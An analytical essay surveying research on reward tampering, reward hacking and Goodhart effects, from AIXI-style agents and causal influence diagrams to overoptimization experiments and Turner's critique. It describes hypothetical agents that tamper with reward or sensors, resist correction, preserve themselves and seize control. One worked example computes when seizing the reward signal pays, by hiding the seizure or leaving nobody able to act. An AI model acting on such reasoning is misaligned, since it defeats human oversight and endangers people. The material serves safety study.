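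Ring and Orseau compare this behaviour with drug use but note that the reinforcement learner can alter its reward without changing its other observations, so it still sees the world accurately and can reason as well as before. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace what they observe, so they can no longer see the world.

In the second half of the paper, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case where the agent's program is always either the original or a "simpleton" that repeats one action and sets its own observations to zero. The original program sets the reward to 1. From then on, the agent gets full reward at exactly those steps where its code is intact. An agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact would value exactly the same futures, so the reinforcement learner's best plan is the same as that agent's.

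This supports premise 4 to some extent, since people who can rewrite the agent's code threaten its survival. But an agent can survive without attacking anyone. Ring and Orseau mention hiding and negotiating, as well as eliminating threats, as ways the goal-seeker might find somewhere safe to use the box. They present their results as statements with supporting arguments instead of theorems, and the exact match with the survivor holds only in the special case.

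### How to read a causal influence diagram

AIXI agents consider everything at once, which makes it hard to see which feature of their design leads to tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams* to identify that feature. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what it is trying to maximize, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

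The office assistant's action can affect its reward by changing the state of the world, in this case by producing a finished expense report. If the assistant can also edit the program that scores its work, its action can affect the reward by changing that program. The company wants the assistant to earn reward by finishing the report.

In these diagrams, an agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. So if no path passes through the scoring program, the agent has no reason to tamper with it. But a path through the program doesn't prove that the agent has a reason to tamper, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another, and the actual numbers might make that dependence zero. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward has nothing to gain by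 changing the function, even if a path passes through it.

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user standing on one square will correct it if the agent passes. Two other squares let the agent change how much reward rocks and diamonds bring. The best plan for a standard reward maximizer is to make both valuable and then push both to the goal area.

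### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite all of their own code, including the reward function. At each step, such an agent predicts the states its plan would lead to and scores them with its current reward function. Let *R*(*S*, *F*) be the reward that function *F* gives to state *S*. A standard agent adds up *R*(*S*ₜ, *F*ₜ), scoring each future state *S*ₜ with the function installed at that time. A present-reward-function agent adds up *R*(*S*ₜ, *F*ₙₒᵥᵥ) instead.

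This gives the agent less reason to tamper with its reward function. If the grid agent's current function rewards rocks, a plan to change the function and then collect diamonds scores badly, because the current function gives nothing for diamonds. A plan to install a function that gives everything the maximum reward doesn't score well either, because the agent doesn't use the new function to compare plans. Similarly, Byrnes's agent declined to short the wire because it judged the plan by the values it already had.

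However, the agent may still take into account that its future reward function will guide its later actions. If it does, it has a reason to protect its current function. In the grid, it avoids the user, leaves the two adjustment squares alone and gathers rocks. It doesn't try to inflate its reward, but it also resists correction, and here its current function is the wrong one.

Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem with an idea from work on agents that people can safely interrupt. The agent plans as if it will always keep its current reward function, ignoring the fact that its later self may follow another one, so it has no reason to change or protect the function. It therefore has no reason to detour around the user, who corrects the function, and the agent gathers diamonds. However, the agent also won't protect its reward function from accidents.

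These results require certain arrows to be missing from the diagram, and each absence is an assumption about the world. For both designs, the reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if other parties can inspect the function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world regardless of what later reward functions are. The agent that plans around its future changes of mind also needs the assumption that its reward functions carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise it might tamper just to learn something from the user's reaction.

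A different remedy lets the agent plan for corrections without resisting them. The agent treats what the user tells it as evidence about a fixed, hidden reward function that it cannot alter. Under similar assumptions, its only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. That is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that it could lead an agent to interrogate its user by force. The designers must also specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants, and a mistake could make the agent ignore a genuine correction.

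### Tampering with what the reward function sees

An agent that leaves its reward function alone can still feed it false information. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes designers who reward an agent for putting an apricot on a plate. They intend the agent to get the reward only by putting a real apricot there, but a sufficiently capable agent could find other ways to produce the same sensory input. *Environmental goals* concludes that a reward button won't work as an alignment method for such agents.

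In another version of the grid, Everitt and colleagues let the agent tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area, so the agent covers its view with pictures and walks there. Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because that function rewards the pictures as much as real diamonds.

One answer is to have the reward function score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. An agent that has just taped a picture to its lens knows that there is no diamond behind it. Bill Hibbard proposed this idea, and Everitt and colleagues show that a version of it removes the agent's incentive to interfere with its predictive model, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model is private. To solve the problem, the reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.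 Otherwise, the agent can still score well by entering a belief state that the function misinterprets. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, because otherwise its beliefs won't include that information.

A reward function can also depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If a strategy reliably does the task, there is always a function of this kind that rewards the agent only while it follows that strategy. But anyone who knew the strategy well enough to write the function could instead program the agent to follow the strategy.

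The designs can work together, and under the stated assumptions the combined agent has no incentive for either kind of tampering. This limits item 18, because it shows that great capability and the pursuit of high reward scores do not by themselves lead to tampering. The agent's response also depends on which rewards it adds up and how it treats its future self.

But Yudkowsky's hypothetical AI wants a high signal to be sent, and an AI with that goal has no reason to judge the future by today's reward function. Everitt and colleagues also limit themselves to outer alignment, specifying what the agent maximizes but not addressing whether a trained network would learn to maximize it. Their designs do not supply a reward function worth protecting either. They considered turning their principles into practical algorithms and testing them an important next step. They do not expect isolation or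 encryption to protect the reward process indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find ways around most defences.

### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent which learns its goal from what it observes has a reason to tamper with its reward, because it can "never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself.

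Their thought experiment begins with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly reports how good the world is. This removes any worry about mistaken graders. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as reward. After a period of ordinary operation, two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen:

- Reward is the number on the box. Cohen calls this the *distal* model, because the box is far from the agent's own computation.
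- Reward is the number the camera sees. He calls this the *proximal* model.

The agent can tell the distal and proximal models apart by putting a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. If the paper has a 1 on it and the box displays 0.6, the agent receives 1, which refutes the distal model, in which reward is the number on the box. No similar test could refute the proximal model, in which reward is the number the camera sees, in favour of the distal one, because every number that reaches the agent passes through the camera. An agent that now maximizes the number the camera sees no longer has a reason to improve the world.

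Cohen went through the argument's assumptions in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. As he described them there, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information, so it tests a hypothesis when the answer is worth more than the test.
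3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent stands to gain.
5. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, some of them probably allow it to take over the world, and a sufficiently advanced agent would find them.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win.

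The first four assumptions lead to the experiment with the paper, and the last two lead from there to disaster. An agent that already has a secure signal can still use more resources, such as energy, to guard it, reducing the chance of losing it from, say, one in a million to one in ten million. When a host suggested that the agent might seal itself in and show itself pieces of paper, Cohen asked what it would do if a comet came. People want some of the same energy to grow food, and assumption 6 implies that they would lose the contest for it. In an article for the technology site The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

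Some of these assumptions are much stronger than others. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second, although he thinks ordinary progress would produce agents that satisfy it. He says the third fails for a chess program, which would need a far more complicated theory to believe that it lives on a planet with a computer it could tamper with. The fourth can fail if the agent cares only about its next few rewards, since an experiment would then use up too much of the time it cares about. The fifth assumes much of what a sceptic would dispute, namely that an agent that wants permanent control can get it, and the box and camera example doesn't help to establish this.

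The test with the sheet of paper also depends on how the agent treats the result. Cohen's agent accepts the number it receives as final evidence about its goal. The learner described by Everitt and colleagues treats what people tell it as evidence about a hidden reward function, so it could decide that a reading taken through its own sheet of paper is not evidence about that function. Such an agent would not have to reach the same conclusion as Cohen's, though Cohen and colleagues have concerns about that family of methods too.

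### Objections to the argument

The hosts of Hear This Idea objected that developers could hold up the sheet of paper themselves during training and mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that they would need some signal to mark them, such as a button. The proximal model would then become "the number the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which is only slightly more complicated and still fits all the data. He conceded that many such measures might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and he wanted researchers to find out whether that could work.

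Another objection was that an agent clever enough to defend itself against comets could just change the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen agreed that it could, but said its developers would notice and shut it down, so the plan is good only if the agent also takes over. For the same reason, he doubts that the argument predicts smaller disasters along the way, since developers would switch off an agent too weak to take over if it did anything that looked bad.

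Cohen thought other AIs could not guard against a takeover if they too would seize their rewards given the chance. The most capable agent could offer to secure every agent's reward forever, and the guards would have no reason to refuse. He also thought setting two agents directly against each other would be unstable, since either might gain an advantage.

The hosts also asked about Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target. On this view, training selects whatever behaviour scored well, and the agent does not have to learn that reward exists. Cohen suggested describing the problem without the word "reward". Imagine an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games and has to work out what counts as success in each one. It must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what to do, and it can interfere with whatever observation it uses. He added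 that he would need strong evidence to believe that a system could maximize reward far better than any person without trying to.

This reply works best for agents that keep learning their goals as they act, which Cohen thinks many valuable jobs require. It is weaker for a system that learned fixed habits in training and no longer sees any reward, though he expects such systems to be of limited use in some settings. He also extends the argument to a chatbot that treats "perfect, that's great" from its user as a sign of success. The chatbot could try to get the user to say those words without doing anything perfectly. But that chatbot wants to hear praise, which is another thing "high reward" might mean to a trained system.

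Yudkowsky uses human evolution as evidence that training on an objective need not instil it. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and learns only from real lives, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. In Cohen's view, a training algorithm with a model of the world could predict such a situation and correct the agent's behaviour before it arose. This is a reason to expect future training to instil a desire for reward more exactly than evolution instilled a desire for offspring, but it is a prediction about algorithms, and nothing in the formal model confirms it.

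### What it means for tampering to be optimal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI that gained control of its reward mechanism would have an incentive to preserve itself and gather power and resources so that the maximal rewards kept coming. They add that, "if feasible", self-preservation together with reward tampering is the best strategy for maximizing reward. They cite the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne for this claim, but Cohen is an author of both papers, so they are not independent support for it.

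The claim is nearly true by definition if its condition holds. When a signal has a highest value and the agent can hold it there permanently, no other strategy can produce more reward. The condition is that the agent can take control of the signal, keep it, and try without losing too much. The "best strategy" is also only the one that ranks highest mathematically, and a real system may never find it. Bengio and colleagues call the likelihood of a catastrophe unknown and base their case for caution on its severity.

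Power-seeking theorems seem to offer more general support. The best known is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues. Suppose an agent must choose between a left path that leads to one final state and a right path that leads to a choice of three. If the four states are given different rewards at random, the best one is on the right three times out of four. If the left path means being switched off, the agent therefore does better to stay on under most assignments of rewards. Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for environments with suitable symmetries. They use "power" to mean, roughly, the ability to achieve many different goals.

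These theorems apply to most reward functions, counted in a particular way, and to agents that act optimally for the one they have. They don't show that training picks goals evenly from that collection, or that a trained system acts optimally for any goal. Keeping options open is also not the same as harming people. The theorems add little about a reward-seeker in particular, because premise 1 fixes its goal and a result about most goals might not hold for that one. Finding out whether a reward-seeker gains from seizing power requires comparing the reward it would get with and without doing so.

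### A worked illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant cares about its total reward over 1,000 steps. If it serves people honestly, it receives 0.9 per step, or 900 in total. If it instead seizes control of the reward signal, it receives 1 per step until people take control back, and nothing after that.

If people retake the signal with probability *p* after each step, the expected total from seizing it is (1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰)/*p*. When *p* is 0.001, this is about 632, so honest service is much better. When *p* is 0.0001, it is about 952, so seizing the signal is better. The two options are equal when *p* is roughly 1 in 4,700.

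The seized signal gives the same reward per step in both cases. Seizure becomes worthwhile only because the assistant has made people less likely to take the signal back. It might do this by hiding what it has done, making itself indispensable, or leaving nobody able to act, and all of these have the same effect in the formula. The harm in premise 4 therefore depends on which is easiest and most reliable.

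The result depends on what happens after people regain control. If they restore the old arrangement at 0.9 a step, the assistant's expected reward is about 963 even with the higher chance of losing the signal, and trying to take control is always better than not trying. The risk of losing the signal deters the assistant only if it would be worse off afterwards than if it had behaved.

A longer horizon makes seizing the signal harder to justify at any given level of risk. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that seizes the signal and has a 0.0001 chance of losing it at each step earns an expected total reward of about 6,300, compared with 9,000 for honest service. An agent that cares about the distant future therefore needs to keep control of the signal for correspondingly longer, which fits Yudkowsky's description of an AI that wants control "forever after" and Cohen's worry about comets.

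A short horizon also changes the comparison because a takeover takes time. Suppose the assistant cares about only 10 steps and must spend 5 of them, unrewarded, seizing the signal. Even if nobody ever takes the signal back, the assistant gets at most 5, compared with 9 for honest service. If seizure still takes 5 steps and the signal is perfectly secure afterward, seizure yields more reward than honest service only when the horizon is longer than 50 steps.

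## Theory and measurements of maximizing an imperfect rating

The agents in the formal models could reach their own reward signal. Suppose instead that the office assistant cannot reach the button and that its users press it honestly. The assistant has learned the rating perfectly, so it knows exactly which work gets a press, including work that users approve by mistake. How much harm it can do by seeking presses depends on which work users misjudge and how badly they misjudge it.

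### Small errors everywhere, or large ones in unfamiliar cases

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre doubted that slightly wrong ratings could be catastrophic, and Wentworth replied that people's ratings are often not even roughly right. Wentworth connected this to *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He said the law is about generalization, not approximation. The danger comes from a rating that fits familiar cases but is far off in unfamiliar ones, because a strong optimizer looks for high ratings wherever it can find them.

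Tyre had a counterexample from his own life. When he was 20 he tried to maximize the number of pages he read per day, and he drifted towards lighter books. The measure failed even though light books are a familiar case. This is a fair objection to the remark as a general law, though the only harm was some easy reading. Tyre accepted that the dangerous failures are those where the rating is far from the truth because there are too few examples to determine it.

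A reader of the dialogue gave an example of this. If asked the highest cost they would accept to save one child dying of leukaemia, most people will say there is no limit. That answer does little harm while nobody can act on it, but a system able to redirect a whole economy could do so, leaving everyone else worse off.

Tyre also wondered whether seeing a trillion examples of happy situations would pin down an AI's concept of happiness along every dimension that people care about. Wentworth thought an AI that aimed at that concept might turn out all right, but he expected training to aim it at the ratings instead, and more examples don't remove a mistake that raters make every time.

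### Picking the best-rated of many options

A simple calculation shows how much harm rating errors do when they are equally large on average for every option. Suppose each option's rating is its true value plus an error, where the two are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The ratings then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-rated of 1,000 options has an expected rating of about 4.6.

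*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a general rule for estimating an option's value from its rating. When value and error both average 0, the expected value is the rating multiplied by Var(value)/(Var(value) + Var(error)). If the two variances are equal, this factor is one half, so an option rated about 4.6 has an expected value of only about 2.3. Selecting for a high rating raises both value and error, in proportion to their variances.

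Someone who could see the true values would have found an option worth about 3.2, so the errors reduce the value of the chosen option by roughly 0.9. Choosing by rating is still better than choosing at random, which yields 0 on average, and it works better with more options. The best-rated of a million options has an expected rating of 6.9 and an expected value of 3.4. If the error had a variance of 9, the best-rated of 1,000 would be worth only about 1.0, but that too would rise with more options. So far Tyre's intuition holds, since people gain from following the rating even though it overstates the value of the option they choose.

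### When errors have heavy tails

A high rating can stop indicating high value if a few errors are enormous. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Financial returns are a well-known example. If value is still normally distributed, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³, then about one option in a million has an error above 100, while a value above 100 practically never occurs. Nearly every option rated above 100 therefore has that rating because of its error, and its value is about the same as a random pick's.

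| Options with a rating of at least | Average value if errors are normal | Average value if errors are heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens whenever four conditions hold:

1. Value and error are independent.
2. Value has a finite mean.
3. The error is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means, roughly, that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them is nearly always responsible.
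4. Value has a sufficiently lighter tail. For some *p* greater than 1, *t*ᵖ times the probability that value exceeds *t*, divided by the probability that the error exceeds *t*, goes to 0 as *t* grows.

The expected value of options rated at least *t* then approaches the expected value of all options. Selecting by rating ends up no better or worse than picking at random, so "catastrophic" in the title means that the gain vanishes.

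Developers who train a language model on ratings usually penalize it for drifting too far from the model they started with. They measure the drift by *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same outputs. This penalty can fail when the ratings are heavy-tailed. If some output has an extremely high rating, the model can raise its average rating a great deal by producing that output very occasionally, which adds almost no divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average rating can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero. If the true value of the outputs is light-tailed, its average stays about where it began.

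Weakening the penalty raises value without limit if value and error are independent, both are light-tailed, and value has no upper limit.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open *reward models*, which developers train to predict human ratings. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chatbot, and searched for strings with unusually high ratings. The ratings looked mostly light-tailed. The search found only modest gains, which required a large divergence. But it covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and both models were small by current standards.

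Independence is the assumption less likely to hold. Suppose raters judge excellent and terrible options perfectly, but add a normally distributed error with variance 4 to mediocre ones, whose values lie between −1 and 1. The ratings are right on average at every level of value, and neither the values nor the errors have heavy tails. Still, almost every option with a very high rating is a mediocre one with a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues constructed this example and say that the expected value approaches 0 as the required rating rises. The limit should be 1, because the better mediocre options need less error to reach a high rating, but harder selection stops helping in both cases.

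A reader of Tyre and Wentworth's dialogue doubted that a rating should be treated as value plus error. The reader argued that the difference between any two unrelated functions can be called an error, but that error will depend on both. One of the researchers who had proved theorems of this kind conceded that independence between value and error was an extremely strong assumption, but he still found the sum natural where a rating leaves out some of what people value or includes some ways of tricking the overseer.

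### Leaving out something people value

Omitting something from a rating can do more damage than random error, because a system may have a reason to use up whatever the rating omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources to spread among several attributes that people value. The system's objective includes only some of those attributes.

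Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100 because attention and screen space are limited. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue and engagement quality.

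Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The system counts only revenue and quality, so it shifts resources evenly towards them. When the site reaches 5 of everything, the total has risen to 20, and anyone who evaluated the system then would call it a success. But revenue and quality can still rise, so the system continues. At 7, 7, 1 and 1, the total is back to 16. If no attribute can go below 0, the system finishes with about 7.1 each of revenue and quality and none of the rest, for a total of 14.1. The starting figures are invented, but the rule is the one in the paper.

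Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum. That minimum might be tolerable, but their main theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee a terrible outcome. The first is, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each additional unit of an attribute adds less utility and takes more resources than the last, under some further technical conditions. The second is that at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, people end up below any given level of utility, whichever incomplete set of attributes the designers chose.

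The possible size of the loss depends on the "far enough" condition. In the website example, a floor of 0 limits the loss to a few points. An unbounded loss requires an attribute that can keep getting worse without limit, and the theorem doesn't identify which real attributes are like that.

The paper also describes two solutions. The system could leave every ignored attribute unchanged, which prevents the loss but is hard to arrange for attributes nobody has listed. Or people could revise the objective regularly, each time including the attributes they currently care about most. This helps as long as the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. The system must also allow the revisions, and one that wants a high score on its current objective may have a reason not to.

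### Mistaking a means for an end

A reward function can be badly wrong even if the people who supplied the data made no mistakes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. If she dislikes them, an assistant that wrongly assumes she likes them will cook her more vegetables when it should have looked for healthier ice cream.

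The standard method for learning a reward function from people's choices assumes that they pick whatever is better in itself, but people often pick a situation for what it leads to. The paper proves that if people choose between single steps this way, the method learns how promising each situation is and treats that as how good it is in itself. With longer stretches of behaviour, it learns a mixture of the two.

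A small mixture can be enough to ruin the result. The paper's example has three states:

- The *common state* is worth 0, and the agent usually spends a long time there before it can leave.
- The *instrumental goal* is worth −1. The agent must pass through it, and it can also stay.
- The *terminal goal* is worth a large amount *M*, after which the agent returns to the common state.

Suppose *M* is 100 and a full circuit takes 100 steps, 98 of them in the common state. Repeating the circuit earns an average of (100 − 1)/100, or 0.99, per step. Suppose also that the learned reward function assigns 5 to the instrumental goal, a twentieth of *M*, because good things usually follow it. Under that function, the circuit earns 1.05 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever, and people get −1 per step, the worst possible average.

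Something similar happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder, where the function rewarded it for being about to succeed.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI therapist might do the same to patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask such a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually for longer. A system that learned from transcripts might treat each short success as an end in itself. It would then get the most successes by keeping the patient at one minute, because a cured patient leaves. The developer would presumably notice and fix that problem, but would then have to find the next one.

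Their theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state example. They expect trouble in other cases where the best states are hard to revisit and some promising but unpleasant state is easy to stay in. They also admit that their exact definition of the mixture is probably too strict to fit real reward functions.

### The rise and fall in experiments

Measuring this effect with people would be expensive, since they would have to judge a huge number of outputs. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a large *gold* reward model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), as a stand-in for human judgement. They used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, set a tenth of these comparisons aside for testing, and trained smaller *proxy* reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

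They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They used reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed *d*(α − β*d*), where α and β depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed *d*(α − β log *d*), which falls more gently. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* formula on data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to *n* = 60,000.

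Bigger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This was surprising because one might expect a more capable model to exploit the proxy faster. In these experiments, a KL penalty raised the gold score no more than stopping early would have.

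The fall in value also rules out the simple model with independent normal errors, in which value never declines. Gao and colleagues concluded that some other effect was involved. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and value are dependent, meaning that whatever earns a response an undeserved high rating may also make it worse.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now very old. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection, sampled 600 responses to each, and had the gold model make up to 300,000 pairwise comparisons of the responses.

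They asked how far one can safely optimize with a given amount of data. They found that the gain over the starting model grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is now the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence the developers allow. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and it held for different proxy sizes, noisy labels and two optimization methods.

So the smaller of *K* and log *M* sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimization has no more information to use and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. More data raises the limit, but very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the possible gain by about 41%.

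Aouad and colleagues derive the same law from a model much like the best-of-1,000 calculation, in which each response has a normally distributed value and the system picks one using limited comparisons. They also prove an upper bound on how much the system can gain, which holds for any way of using the comparisons. The bound doesn't cover how much the system could lose by continuing to optimize anyway.

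Both experiments used a gold model in place of human raters, so a falling gold score means that this model rated the responses lower. The systems only wrote text, and nothing in the set-up could have harmed anyone.

### From lost value to lost lives

The results so far are far from showing that people would die, as Yudkowsky predicts in item 20. With heavy-tailed errors, value returns to its starting level, which was that of an ordinary language model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem allows unlimited losses, but to get deaths from it, one must also assume that the objective ignores human survival or gives it too little weight, and that the system gains by using what people need to live.

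*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), also by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, comes closest to supplying the missing step. It describes most known cases of reward hacking as harmless and examines when a fixed objective that scores only outcomes would lead to catastrophe. It compares a robot controlled by a random network, which falls over, with a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function. The second robot rearranges the world into whatever that function scores highest, which probably looks nothing like a world people could want.

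The paper defines "catastrophe" as an expected value below a threshold somewhere between those two results. If the system is capable enough, avoiding catastrophe takes an impractical amount of information about what people want. Less capability is safer, and the right amount produces something valuable, which fits the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid works as before, and if it acts at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted. It therefore has to be very good at its job to do serious damage.

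The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that nearly all possible outcomes are worth close to nothing while the present world is worth a lot. Someone who believes this already believes most of what makes item 20 frightening, since a world without people would presumably be one of the worthless outcomes. But the threshold only marks a large loss of value, and a ruined economy with everyone alive could also fall below it. The argument also concerns a single objective that stays fixed while the system becomes extremely capable. The office assistant's users are in a better position as long as they can still change what they press the button for.

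## Experiments on whether training makes models seek reward

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives the best-known reason to doubt premise 1, that the system wants exactly a high reward signal. Turner argues that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations came before the reward, rather than giving the agent a goal, and that these computations may have nothing to do with reward.

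The arithmetic of training helps to explain this. In one of the simplest algorithms, called REINFORCE, the training program adjusts the system's internal numbers θ after the system takes an action *a* in a situation *s*:

change in θ = α × *R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the system takes that action, and the term with ∇ is the direction in which to move θ to make the action more likely. The constant α and the reward *R* only set the size of the step. If the office assistant checks the receipts before filing an expense claim and the user presses the button, *R* is 1 and the assistant becomes more likely to check receipts. If the user doesn't press it, *R* is 0 and nothing changes. The assistant doesn't need to know about the log for this to work, and nothing in the formula gives it a desire for more 1s. It could still acquire that desire if thinking about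 the button helped lead to the presses.

Turner's example is an agent that learns to put trash away. Training strengthens the computations that get trash put away, and these come to guide the agent in many situations. If the agent later found its reward button and understood that pressing it would make it care about the button, it would expect that pressing it would mean less trash gets put away, so it would leave the button alone. Byrnes's agent declined to short the wire for the same reason.

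Turner also objects to treating reward as a statement of what the designers want. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer has no interest in lifted paws, but the treat moves the dog towards standing. Turner thinks designers should similarly ask how a reward will change the system that receives it.

### Turner's response to Yudkowsky

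When Turner went through *AGI Ruin*, he agreed that nobody should want an AI that mainly values its own reward, because it wouldn't value people. But he didn't consider item 18 central to alignment. If a reward signal is meant to shape the system, it doesn't have to be safe to maximize or be ground truth about alignment.

He also replied that if item 19 is right, and nobody knows how to make a trained system care about particular things in the world, then nobody knows how to make one care about its sense data or its rewards either.

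Turner also rejected Yudkowsky's use of evolution as the only known case. Billions of human brains have each learned values under the influence of their own reward circuitry. He thinks this learning process is much closer than natural selection to how developers train an AI, and that people do not simply end up valuing whatever their reward circuitry rewards.

All of this challenges premise 1 but not the conditional claim, since Turner doesn't argue that an AI that did want exactly high reward would be safe. Yudkowsky also doubts premise 1, so he and Turner disagree less about the prediction than about whether the case is worth discussing. Turner thinks designers should never have aimed for a system that pursues the reward signal.

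Even if training need not make a model seek reward, it still could. Byrnes replied to Turner that developers could make an agent want reward on purpose, as in his reward button example. A system might also pursue reward as a means to something else. One commentator on Turner's essay imagined aliens who train a human captive to complete their sentences and operate on his brain after each mistake. The captive probably wouldn't come to love high scores, but to stop the operations he might read the answers off a card the aliens had left in view.

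### Small agents that did not maximize their reward

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small agents whose best possible behaviour he could work out, and they fell well short of it. Each agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid. Reaching the goal quickly gives a reward of almost 1. Each agent also has three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and can grow over time.

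The total drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and it starts at 0.75. At each step, the agent receives a reward equal to the fall in its drive. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so the agent can never earn more than 0.75 from its needs. This limit might seem to make the reward safe from abuse.

Metoyer then let one of the agent's actions reset all three needs to zero. Using the reset at the start gives the full 0.75 at once, and nearly all the remaining reward comes from the task. A perfect reward-maximizer would use it once or twice and then go to the goal. On all 200 layouts he checked, this strategy gets a total reward of at least 1.46, with later rewards counted slightly less. The trained agents got about 0.7. Only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset learned to solve the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On another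 task, none of the 20 runs with the reset learned to solve it, compared with all 20 without it.

The press rates don't support describing these agents as addicts. An agent choosing among its seven actions at random would press the reset on 14.3% of steps. In the four settings of the main task, the trained agents typically pressed it on 6%, 10%, 19% and 27% of steps, and their choice of actions stayed close to random. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that the agents failed to learn the task. A small penalty for each press greatly improved the results. In one setting, 1 of 20 runs solved the task with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1.

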